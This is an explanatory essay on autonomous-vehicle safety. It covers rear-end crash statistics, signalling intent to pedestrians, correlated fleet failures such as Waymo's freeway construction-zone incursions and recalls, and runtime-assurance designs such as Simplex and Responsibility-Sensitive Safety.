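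Being hit from behind can also make up a large share of a driverless car's crashes because the car drives well and has fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 20 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. Over the same distance, driverless cars have 32 crashes, 12 of them from behind. That is about 38% of their crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers, even though they were hit from behind 40% fewer times. To find out whether other drivers hit driverless cars unusually often, researchers have to compare rates per mile.

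The comparison by Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the city streets where Waymo's driverless cars drove between 2021 and 2024, they ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than other cars did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The overall reduction was 68%. The smaller reduction in being hit from behind makes sense, because a car has less control over what happens behind it.

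Waymo's own *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It found a slight increase in crashes from behind in Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog, though the rate across all cities can still be lower.

Earlier test cars did much worse. Goodall compared crashes and mileage from reports that companies had to file in California with a study that had recorded about 3,500 ordinary drivers over 33.6 million miles. Such recordings can include bumps that nobody reported to the police. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human drivers. The gap was smaller when he compared only urban driving. Either driverless cars have since become easier to follow, or Goodall's figures are worse partly because he counted minor contacts, which Teoh and colleagues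 left out.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a method that needs no mileage data, so it could include companies that don't publish theirs. Among rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal. If automated cars were hit more often because they braked abruptly, this ratio would make their driving look better than it is.

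Jang looked for signs that automated cars brake abruptly and found none. Of the automated cars hit from behind, 52% were standing still at impact, compared with 65% of the human-driven cars. This is fairly weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

In other kinds of crash, automated cars were standing still in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars, and in 42% of crashes where one vehicle turned into the other's path, compared with 5%. Some drivers may have moved because they expected the automated car to start moving. But a car that stops whenever somebody comes too close will also be standing still when a crash happens, so we can't tell from these figures how many drivers misjudged it.

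Crashes during left turns across oncoming traffic are a more direct test of prediction, because the turning driver has to judge what the approaching car will do. Their share of crashes was between a quarter and a half as large for automated cars as for human-driven ones. This is some evidence that people do not often misjudge an oncoming automated car, although Jang used a language model to classify the crashes and could not check its accuracy on left-turn crashes.

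Another reason for care is that companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven.

The evidence makes it unlikely that surprise greatly increases rear-end crashes involving Waymo's current cars. It doesn't measure how often people misjudge what the cars will do, because most wrong guesses lead to honking or swerving rather than a crash.

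### Signs, sounds and lights

A car standing at a crossing may be waiting for a pedestrian or about to move off, and people nearby can't tell which from its motion. Some designers therefore want to display the car's plan on its exterior. Bloomfield and colleagues mention LED signs such as "waiting for you to cross" and "going now, don't cross", and projections onto screens attached to the car.

Experiments with people inside automated cars give some support for announcing a plan. In *Perceived safety and predictability of human/AV interactions*, Figalova, He and colleagues (2023) report two simulator experiments in which participants monitored a partly automated car on a two-lane highway. In the first, another vehicle merged 18 times, and the researchers varied the merging distance and how hard it braked. Participants rated the risk from 0 to 10 by pressing a sensor during the drive, and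 gave a spoken rating after each merge. The motion of nearby vehicles relative to the car explained most of the variation in their ratings.

The second experiment tested five interfaces in the same merging scenario. Sound that described the car's manoeuvre helped people understand the automation and contributed to their feeling safer and trusting it more. This is encouraging, but a pedestrian has no time to get used to an interface and is harder to reach with one because she is outside the car. The experiments also measured felt risk and trust, which are different from correctly predicting the car's next action.

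The finding about relative motion suggests that a sign would only supplement what people learn from the car's movement. A car travelling at 50 km/h is about 42 metres away three seconds before it reaches a crossing. At that distance, a pedestrian will probably notice the car slowing before she can read a message. A sign should be most useful when the car is close and nearly stationary.

A message displayed on a self-driving car can mislead the people around it. A sign that reads "waiting for you to cross" is visible to a pedestrian on the left, another on the right and a cyclist behind them, but the car may be waiting for only one of them. The sign also gives no information about a second car in the next lane. If the car's planner makes a new decision every tenth of a second, the sign can become false while somebody is reading it.

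Rare errors matter more if people come to rely on the sign. If 3,000 cars each show it 100 times a day, and it is wrong once in 100,000 times, there will be three wrong messages a day. Pedestrians who still wait for the car to stop will mostly be unharmed, but those who have learned to step out as soon as the sign lights up will lack that protection. Before approving such a sign, designers need to know both whether people understand it and how it changes their behaviour.

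### When the observer is another machine

A driverless car's software has no theory of mind, but it also tends to predict that other vehicles will behave as if people were driving them. Developers usually train its prediction model on recorded traffic, in which most vehicles had human drivers. When another company puts a new controller on the same streets, its vehicles may drive differently from those in the recordings. This distribution shift can make the model's predictions less accurate.

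Suppose that in the recordings used to train a prediction model, 50 of every 1,000 cars slowed beside a row of parked vans, and 45 of those 50 then pulled in. The model learns that a car slowing there has a 90% chance of pulling in. Then a new driverless fleet arrives whose cars slow beside every row of vans in case a pedestrian is hidden between them. If the fleet supplies 200 of every 1,000 cars, all 200 slow and drive on, while about 40 of the other 800 slow and 36 of those pull in. Of the 240 cars that slow, 36 pull in, or 15%. The old model still predicts 90%, so a car that relies on it may start to overtake another car that is about to speed up.

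The developers could train the model to recognise the new fleet's cars and predict their behaviour separately. They would need recordings of those cars in many situations, but such recordings are scarce when the fleet first appears and may be out of date after its next software update.

The problem is harder if both machines learn at the same time. Two robots might meet head-on in a corridor every day. They can pass if both keep to their own right or both to their own left. On Monday one keeps right and the other keeps left, so they meet along the same wall and neither can pass. Overnight, each robot's software adapts to what the other did. On Tuesday both have switched sides, and they block each other again. If both keep learning this way, they can repeat the mistake every day, because each one's forecast of the other is out of date by the time the robot acts on it.

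Updating only one robot overnight would solve the problem, and so would a rule that every robot keeps right. Real controllers would probably break the pattern by chance eventually. But the example shows that more data doesn't always improve a forecast when the behaviour being predicted changes in response to the forecast.

People adapt too, like the man in the cafeteria who kept stepping in front of the robot. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a poll by the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear, with other universities, which found that human drivers would "bully" automated cars because they see the cars as cautious and law-abiding. Polls record what people say they would do, so this is only weak evidence of how they actually drive. According to the guidance, where nearly every vehicle is automated, as on some military sites, a human driver may become the less predictable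 one, and staff would have to adapt again.

### Sending the plan instead of guessing it

Machines could avoid some of this guesswork by sending each other their plans. A car might broadcast that it will move into the left lane in two seconds, and a car behind it in that lane could make room. The receiving car would not need any information about the sender's cost function or training data. However, this works only if several conditions hold.

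- **Shared meaning:** Both cars must agree on the format, the time and the place. If a lane is 3.5 metres wide and the sender's estimate of its position is off by two metres, the message may refer to the wrong lane.
- **Speed:** At 100 km/h a car travels 5.6 metres in a fifth of a second, so a message that arrives late describes a situation that has already changed.
- **Trust:** A dishonest sender could clear its own path by announcing that it is about to run a red light. A digital signature can prove who sent the message, but not that it is true.
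- **Commitment:** The receiver has to know how long the plan will hold and when the sender may abandon it.

Commitment is probably the hardest condition for a planner to meet. The car behind the slow van in the earlier example could switch between overtaking and waiting after a tiny change in one estimate, so if it broadcasts its current plan every tenth of a second, its messages may contradict each other. If it instead broadcasts a commitment to stay behind the van for four seconds, other drivers can rely on that, but the car gives up a chance to pass. The commitment also needs an exception for emergencies, when an accurate prediction matters most.

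Plans can also depend on each other. A car may plan to merge only if its neighbour slows down, while the neighbour plans to slow down only if the car merges. Even if both broadcast their plans accurately, neither could determine what to do next. They would need a way to propose and accept a joint plan, which takes more messages and more time.

A message only helps if one vehicle sends it and the other can use it. If 30% of vehicles have the equipment and encounters are random, both vehicles have it in only 9% of encounters. Most pedestrians and cyclists have none. A company can connect its own fleet without waiting for others, as a warehouse operator can with its robots, but its cars would still have to predict what everyone else will do.

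### Many cars with one controller

Cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so they may make the same unexpected choice in the same place. One evening in April 2024, a Waymo was returning to its depot in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* reports the company's account that the car pulled over in an area blocked by cones. The only other route was the freeway, which the company's cars in the Bay Area then used only with a human driver. Other vehicles, some with human drivers and some without, followed the car into the closed area. Six Waymos ended up there, and the company took up to 30 minutes to clear all the lanes.

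The Waymo was only getting out of the traffic, but the human drivers behind it probably assumed it had found a way through, as people often do when somebody drives past a cone with apparent confidence.

The other Waymos may have followed the first in much the same way, or each may have made the same decision independently, since they had the same software and were not allowed on the freeway either. The company's account is consistent with both explanations. If the cars decided independently, spacing them further apart would not have helped, because each would have turned into the closure when it got there.

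Larger groups of driverless cars have stopped at the same time. In December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo cars to stall and hold up traffic. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the driverless-taxi service of the technology company Baidu, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said passengers could get out and nobody was injured. Some passengers stayed inside, in some cases for nearly two hours, because of heavy traffic.

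Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping in place. It also reports several rear-end crashes involving drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars in time. If this explanation is right, each car followed a rule its developers had written. A driver behind one of them could not have known that it had lost its connection, and had no reason to expect it to stop on a main road.

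A forecast based on single cars would badly underestimate such an event. Wuhan had more than 1,000 of these cars, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in traffic on one evening in 1,000. If the stops are independent, an average of one car will stop each evening, and seven or more will stop on only about one evening in 12,000. But if the stops have a shared cause, the same average could mean that 100 cars stop at once on one evening in 100. Drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but 100 may block the main road and the alternative routes.

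Identical controllers also make vehicles easier for peers to predict. Human drivers differ, so a cyclist learns only a little about the next driver from the last one. But if she has seen a Waymo wait for her at a junction twenty times, she has good evidence that every other Waymo with the same software will wait in a similar situation. That evidence can become outdated for the whole fleet overnight, though, if the company installs an update that she has no way of noticing.

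The Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi permits for several months after incidents with driverless cars, and had restored them by late July 2026 (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). The final draft of a mandatory national standard, dated June, would require a car's on-board system to handle a lost connection sensibly. This could let a car leave the traffic lane before it stops, which drivers behind it would find easier to anticipate. But if a hundred cars lose their connection at once, they will all start the same manoeuvre, and those on the same stretch of road may head for the same lay-by.

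## How the three difficulties make each other worse

A developer can forget a requirement, an analyst can approve a system on too little evidence, and a driver can misjudge a car. These mistakes can do little harm when they occur on separate occasions, but they are worse when they all matter in the same unusual situation, and there are reasons to expect that this will happen often.

### Tape across the corridor

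In a hypothetical example from the warehouse, a cleaner has mopped the corridor and stretched plastic tape across it at waist height to keep people off the wet floor. The developer wrote requirements for people, shelves and trolleys but never thought of tape.

Testers derive most of their tests from the requirements, so nobody has tested how the robot responds to tape, and the analyst receives a list on which every test was passed. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, repeat a warning that if people use a system in a way its designer did not anticipate, the safety analysis "is likely to break down completely". That overstates the effect of one strip of tape, since the robot will still stop for anyone standing behind it, but the analyst has no idea how often it will drive onto a wet floor.

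The supervisor who briefs the staff relies on the same documents. She can tell them that the robot stops for people and trolleys, but not what it does when it reaches tape. Most of them assume that it stops, as they would, but it drives straight through because its scanner sits at ankle height and misses the tape.

The staff then give up on tape and push a pallet across the corridor whenever the floor is wet. The developer had assumed that pallets stay in their racks, so the robots now run into blocked routes that their map shows as open. They detour through the loading bay, where forklifts reverse and nobody had planned for so many robots.

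When the developer hears about this, she trains the robot to recognise tape. The analyst now has to judge a new version with almost no record, in a warehouse where the robot has changed how people work since the old version passed its tests. Fisher and colleagues expect both a system and its surroundings to change after certification, so that the assumptions behind the approval may no longer hold.

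### One in a million or one in 400

Multiplying the failure rates of the developer, the analyst and the staff gives the chance that all three fail together only if their failures are independent. Suppose one meeting in 100 involves something the requirements don't cover, one in 100 involves something the tests would have missed, and in one in 100 the person nearby guesses wrong. If these failures are independent, all three coincide in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of meetings, or one in a million. With 10,000 meetings a month, that is about once in eight years.

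Tape is a shared cause of all three lapses. If one meeting in 100 involves a situation like this, the tests miss it half the time, and the person nearby then guesses wrong half the time, all three lapses coincide in one meeting in 400. With 10,000 meetings a month, that happens 25 times a month.

The rate of each lapse can still be one in 100, so a manager who measured them separately would get the same three figures in both warehouses. She might even prefer the warehouse with the common cause. Almost 3% of meetings have at least one lapse when the lapses are independent, but at most 2.25% do when they overlap as described, because more of them fall in the same meetings.

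The halves are invented, and the real fractions are hard to measure. Someone would have to record, for the same encounters, what the requirements covered, what the tests had tried and what the people nearby expected. The developer, the analyst and the people nearby each have only part of that information.

### Thirteen cars on three dates

Waymo started offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The industry had long assumed that freeways would be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). But Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". An engineering director at the company added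 that construction and police activity, both of which later caused trouble, can be different on freeways.

In March 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo's robotaxis to drive at up to 65 mph, including on highways. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the commission cited Waymo's attention to improving its technology and safety practices, and turned down a request from Los Angeles for hearings on disputed facts. Waymo didn't begin public freeway rides until 20 months later, so the commission could judge the company's methods but had no record of driverless service on freeways to review.

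Other drivers knew the cars from city streets. In the serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, Waymo's own mistakes were "almost always mistakes of excessive caution". A driver who had learned this would expect a Waymo to be cautious when it met something odd on a freeway.

The first known problems came in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026 one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same, according to the amended filing for the June recall at NHTSA. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. The committee met the following day and imposed restrictions again. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway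 rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

Thirteen independent lapses would rarely fall on just three dates. The cars shared their software, and several probably reached the same closure on the same night.

Waymo attributed the defect to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A closed lane is often the emptiest part of a freeway, so a planner that recognises the cones but gives them too little weight may move into the lane to avoid a merging lorry. Software that classifies the cones as stray objects would not treat the lane as closed. The two faults need different repairs, and Waymo's wording leaves open how many cars each one affected.

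By 17 May Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with freeway closures. But tests based only on the April events would have covered ramps with closure signs, and would have missed what happened on 18 May, when cars already on the freeway entered the closed lanes from the next lane. California's regulators probably had less information than Waymo, since the April events happened in Arizona and the federal filing that describes them dates from June.

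People on the road could see the danger but could not predict what the car would do. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger on a freeway trip to San Francisco in May. He told reporters that he noticed construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up and police chased it until it left the highway. A worker behind the cones would have had even less warning, because drivers normally stay on the other side.

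### The June repair

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. On 16 June, the company started installing software that was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures, and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

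According to the amended filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo may have spent the month in between driving without public passengers, but neither source shows whether it did.

Judging by the filings, the federal regulator, NHTSA, learned rather late what had changed. In its original filing, on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" in general terms. It filed a fuller description on 2 July, a week after the date it gives for the first cars returning to freeways. Neither document contains test results.

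A few weeks of driving could not have shown that the repair worked. If the fleet passed 100 freeway closures a week and the old fault sent a car into one in every 200, the fleet would still have a 22% chance of going three weeks without an incursion even if the new software had repaired nothing. The chance of going ten weeks without one would be below 1%, but by then the company might well have installed another version. The calculation treats closures as independent, but ten cars passing the same cones on the same night provide much less evidence than ten cars passing ten different closures.

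The fault that prompted the repair also shaped it. The repair included a better response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes this only for a car that detects it may be in a construction zone, and police also hold up freeway traffic for other reasons.

Meanwhile, on 14 August, the state's utilities commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle model. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already approved both the area and the vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the approval letter, covers the passenger safety plan, not the freeway repair. In September Waymo added freeways in Austin. Each new road added closures that the earlier driving had not covered.

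Drivers beside the cars could not see any of these changes. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* also cites an earlier report that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively to make their driving more confident. If that second-hand account is right, people who had learned to expect cautious driving from the cars had outdated expectations.

### Eleven incidents and a traffic break

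The cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. The second freeway recall covers nearly 4,500 vehicles and followed 11 incidents since 1 October, according to the filing reported in Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Waymo adjusted where its cars could operate to reduce the risk. Three more incidents followed on 9 November.

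Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times. This is only limited reassurance, because there were so few incidents. Even if each incursion had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 incursions. The evidence is weaker still because at least six of the 11 came in two clusters.

On the day Waymo narrowed the operating area, one of its cars met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, California Highway Patrol (CHP) cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back while a crew clears the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he moved to California. The first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the swerving patrol car.

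According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer then swerved into the gap. The CHP said several officers had to use their cars as a barrier, and that the Waymo then stayed back with the other traffic. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that the agency had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

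In this case, Waymo could have known a good deal beforehand. Traffic breaks are routine in California, and the company had said a year earlier that police activity on freeways was different. On 6 November, Waymo also finished installing the update it had made in response to a collision in May, for cars that meet officers directing traffic at intersections. An officer weaving a patrol car across a freeway is giving the same order in a different way. What Waymo had required or tested for traffic breaks is not public.

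The officers were in a position to know much less. They rely on drivers understanding flashing lights and a car across their path, as even Hogan, a newcomer, did. The crew clearing debris relied on the officers. Hogan points out that a car that gets past such a barrier would be driving towards people who believe the road is closed.

Afterwards the officers had a reason to change their practice. They might block any Waymo that comes near, or leave smaller gaps, and road crews might park a truck where cones used to be enough. Waymo's cars would then meet roadblocks unlike those in their training data, much as the robots met pallets. This is a guess, because no published evidence shows that officers or crews have made such changes. The freeway case supports the other links better than this one.

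The DMV's order, which took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into construction zones where people were working. The DMV also noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the incidents in May.

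By then the regulator knew that the first repair had not been enough, and it could act without waiting for an injury or knowing why the cars drove between the cones. But it now has to decide what would count as a better repair. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". A requirement that covers only the situations in the order may miss the next one, but nobody can list every situation on a freeway, so the regulator faces the same specification gap as the developer.

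Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane fault, and on 30 November Planetizen described the freeway rides as paused. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

The remedy may take some time if Philip Koopman is right about the cause. According to Clubic, he thinks Waymo's cars mishandle details such as the gap between two cones because the company has moved to a learned controller. Such a controller can fail when something familiar appears in an unusual setting, and retraining it may disrupt other behaviour. But badly ordered priorities in hand-written code would also explain the incidents, and the cause Waymo gave in June is consistent with either explanation.

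### Who caught the mistakes

So far the case seems to support the claim that the difficulties make each other worse. But nobody reported an injury in the closed lanes, partly because people and rules at one level made up for failures at another.

The officers on Interstate 280 saw where the Waymo was heading and filled the gap, so they didn't need to predict its next move. The car's software also helped by making it hesitate and then stay back. A car that fails to understand a closure can still brake for a truck parked inside it, and Hogan thinks Waymos are good enough at avoiding collisions that even one past the barrier would probably have caused no great harm.

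The calculation should include recoveries like this. If people nearby, or the car itself, rescue nine out of ten of the warehouse meetings in which all three lapses coincide, the rate falls from one in 400 to one in 4,000, which is still 250 times the rate for independent lapses. The chance of recovery may also depend on the same odd situation. A crew working at night with its back to the road cannot block a car the way officers can when they see one coming in slow traffic.

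Remote assistance also works better on city streets than on freeways. On a city street, a car that meets a situation it can't handle can usually stop and wait for advice. Andrew Hawkins, an editor at The Verge, says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delays matter far more at 70 mph, when the car may have a fraction of a second to respond. At that speed, it would travel more than 150 metres during a five-second exchange with an assistant. Stopping in the lane to wait can also cause a crash, as it did on US 101 in October 2025.

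Reporting rules also reduced the difficulties. Waymo's committee took up the events of 19 April and 18 May the next day, but outsiders know the dates and the number of cars because federal law required the company to describe the defect. Those details showed that the incidents came in clusters, which a yearly crash total would have hidden. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but a crash rate leaves out incursions without a collision.

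Surprised bystanders can also supply evidence. Passengers in another vehicle filmed the traffic break, and the video drew more than 3.3 million views within days. The DMV then cited the incident when it explained its order. It is unclear how much the video influenced the regulator, but a developer who had no requirement for traffic breaks now has a reason to write one. Bystanders can therefore help narrow the specification gap, provided that someone reports what surprised them.

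California has made this easier. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket, so they told the company about the "glitch", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let police cite the company, and let the department restrict part of a fleet's operations instead of suspending its permit, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official request, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

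The two-minute rule suits a fire or a crime scene better than a traffic break. Patrol cars moving at 30 mph cover a mile in two minutes, so the forbidden area would have to move with them. On 6 November the officers had seconds to deal with a car beside them, and blocking it was quicker.

Taking the cars off the freeway was the most dependable correction because, unlike partial limits, it didn't require Waymo to predict where incidents would occur. After the April incidents, Waymo imposed restrictions only until it had improved how the cars handled closures, and seven more cars entered closed lanes in May. It narrowed the operating area on 6 November and had three more incidents on 9 November. But a full withdrawal also stops the company from collecting evidence of how its cars drive on the freeway without a human driver.

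### One company on one kind of road

The sequence of events on the freeways is consistent with the links between the levels, but it does not prove that each step caused the next. The November incursions may have had a different cause from those in May. If so, the June repair worked and a separate fault caused the later incursions. The DMV treated the incidents as one pattern, which is reasonable for a regulator that must protect road crews but does not show that they had the same cause.

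Outsiders also can't calculate how often the cars fail at closures, because the recall reports give the number of cars that went wrong but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, but its statements about the ban don't include how many used a freeway. Eleven incursions could be a small share of the closures the cars met or a worrying one. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and without figures for both, it's impossible to tell from this case whether they or the cars do so more often.

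Freeways are probably a hard test of the links between the three difficulties, because speed leaves people or remote assistants less time to recover a situation, and closures depend on temporary signs, cones and police cars. On city streets, the same company has reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, despite years of updates and expansion, so the difficulties evidently don't always lead to more injuries. But the school-bus violations continued after a repair, which shows that the same situation can need repeated corrections off freeways too.

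Other companies may do better or worse than Waymo, but according to Clubic they will very likely face similar obstacles when they reach the same stage. A rival that drove fewer freeway miles would have fewer incidents to report even if its cars handled closures no better.

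## Limiting what the system may do instead of predicting it

A ban on autonomous cars using freeways works without anyone predicting what a car will do next, and engineers can build similar limits into the machine itself. If a simple component always brakes before the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead, nobody has to foresee every action of the planner or network that normally drives it. The developer, the certifier and the driver ahead only need to know the limit and have good reason to believe the car stays within it.

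Limiting what a system may do is the best general answer engineers have to the difficulties described so far, and it works in service. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats the rescue as an example of a much wider method. The system's designers had to calculate the last moment at which the aircraft could still pull up, but they did not have to predict when a pilot would faint.

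### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argued that machine learning was making it more important. A Simplex system has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a run-time monitor that chooses between them. Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

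1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still keep the machine within its limits after that action.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the action. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller gets control back once the machine is well inside its limits again.

The second step must check that the machine can stay within its limits, as well as that it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent it from doing so. A car that can brake at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from a wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2*ad*) metres per second, so the check must use that speed as the limit.

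The monitor has to switch a little before the boundary, because the machine keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, based on how fast the machine's state can change and the time until the next check. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a pallet, can brake at 2 m/s², and has a monitor that runs every tenth of a second. It needs 56 centimetres to stop, but before the next check the complex controller could accelerate at 1 m/s², taking the robot 15.5 centimetres further and raising its speed to 1.6 metres per second. It would then need 64 centimetres to stop, so the monitor must switch when the pallet is about 80 centimetres away.

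For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the boundary beforehand. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the machine's current state at every check. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position the car could reach and switches to the fallback if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another car could reach. This takes more computing while the car is driving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching rule can only be as good as the engineers' description of the states from which the fallback can recover. If they leave out some of those states, the monitor will interrupt the complex controller when nothing is wrong.

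The method appeals to analysts because the proof only has to cover the monitor and the simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers don't need to repeat it when they change that controller. A developer could retrain her network every few weeks without invalidating the calculation about the pallet. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that the method should add to confidence in the complex controller and can't replace that confidence.

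ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft from the standards body ASTM International, applies this idea to functions too complex to assure by conventional methods. The developer must put such a function behind a safety monitor that switches control to a recovery function before the aircraft exceeds its limits. The developer must also assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires. This avoids much of the traceability problem, because analysts can trace those parts to requirements even if they can't trace a network's weights.

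A complex controller's output can be within the limit and still be wrong. A monitor that rejected any altitude above 39,000 feet would block the thirteen-number network's output of 40,000 feet at 65 tonnes. But it would allow the network's output at 64.6 tonnes, 38,480 feet, which is 400 feet too high.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to set such limits for traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from five rules that most drivers would accept: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that nobody has given you, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. They turned these rules into formulas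 that a computer can check.

The formula for the following distance assumes a bad case. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

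Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres while reacting, plus 0.4 metres because it speeds up. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop from 21.5 metres per second. The front car travels 25 metres before it stops, so the gap must be at least 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below this value, the rear car must, after its reaction time, brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car never hits the car ahead if it follows this rule. It starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a crash until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of this proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving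 theorems about moving machines, and a way to turn the model into code for which the proof still holds.

The proof is possible because it leaves out most of driving. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the method is more about breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked than about how to drive safely. A planner or a network can choose the car's actions in any way, as long as those actions meet the conditions.

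Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a car following the RSS rules will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everybody followed them. But a car following the rules can still be hit. They point out that the only way to rule this out is to stay in the car park, since a car in the middle lane of a busy freeway can't escape if the cars around it drive into it.

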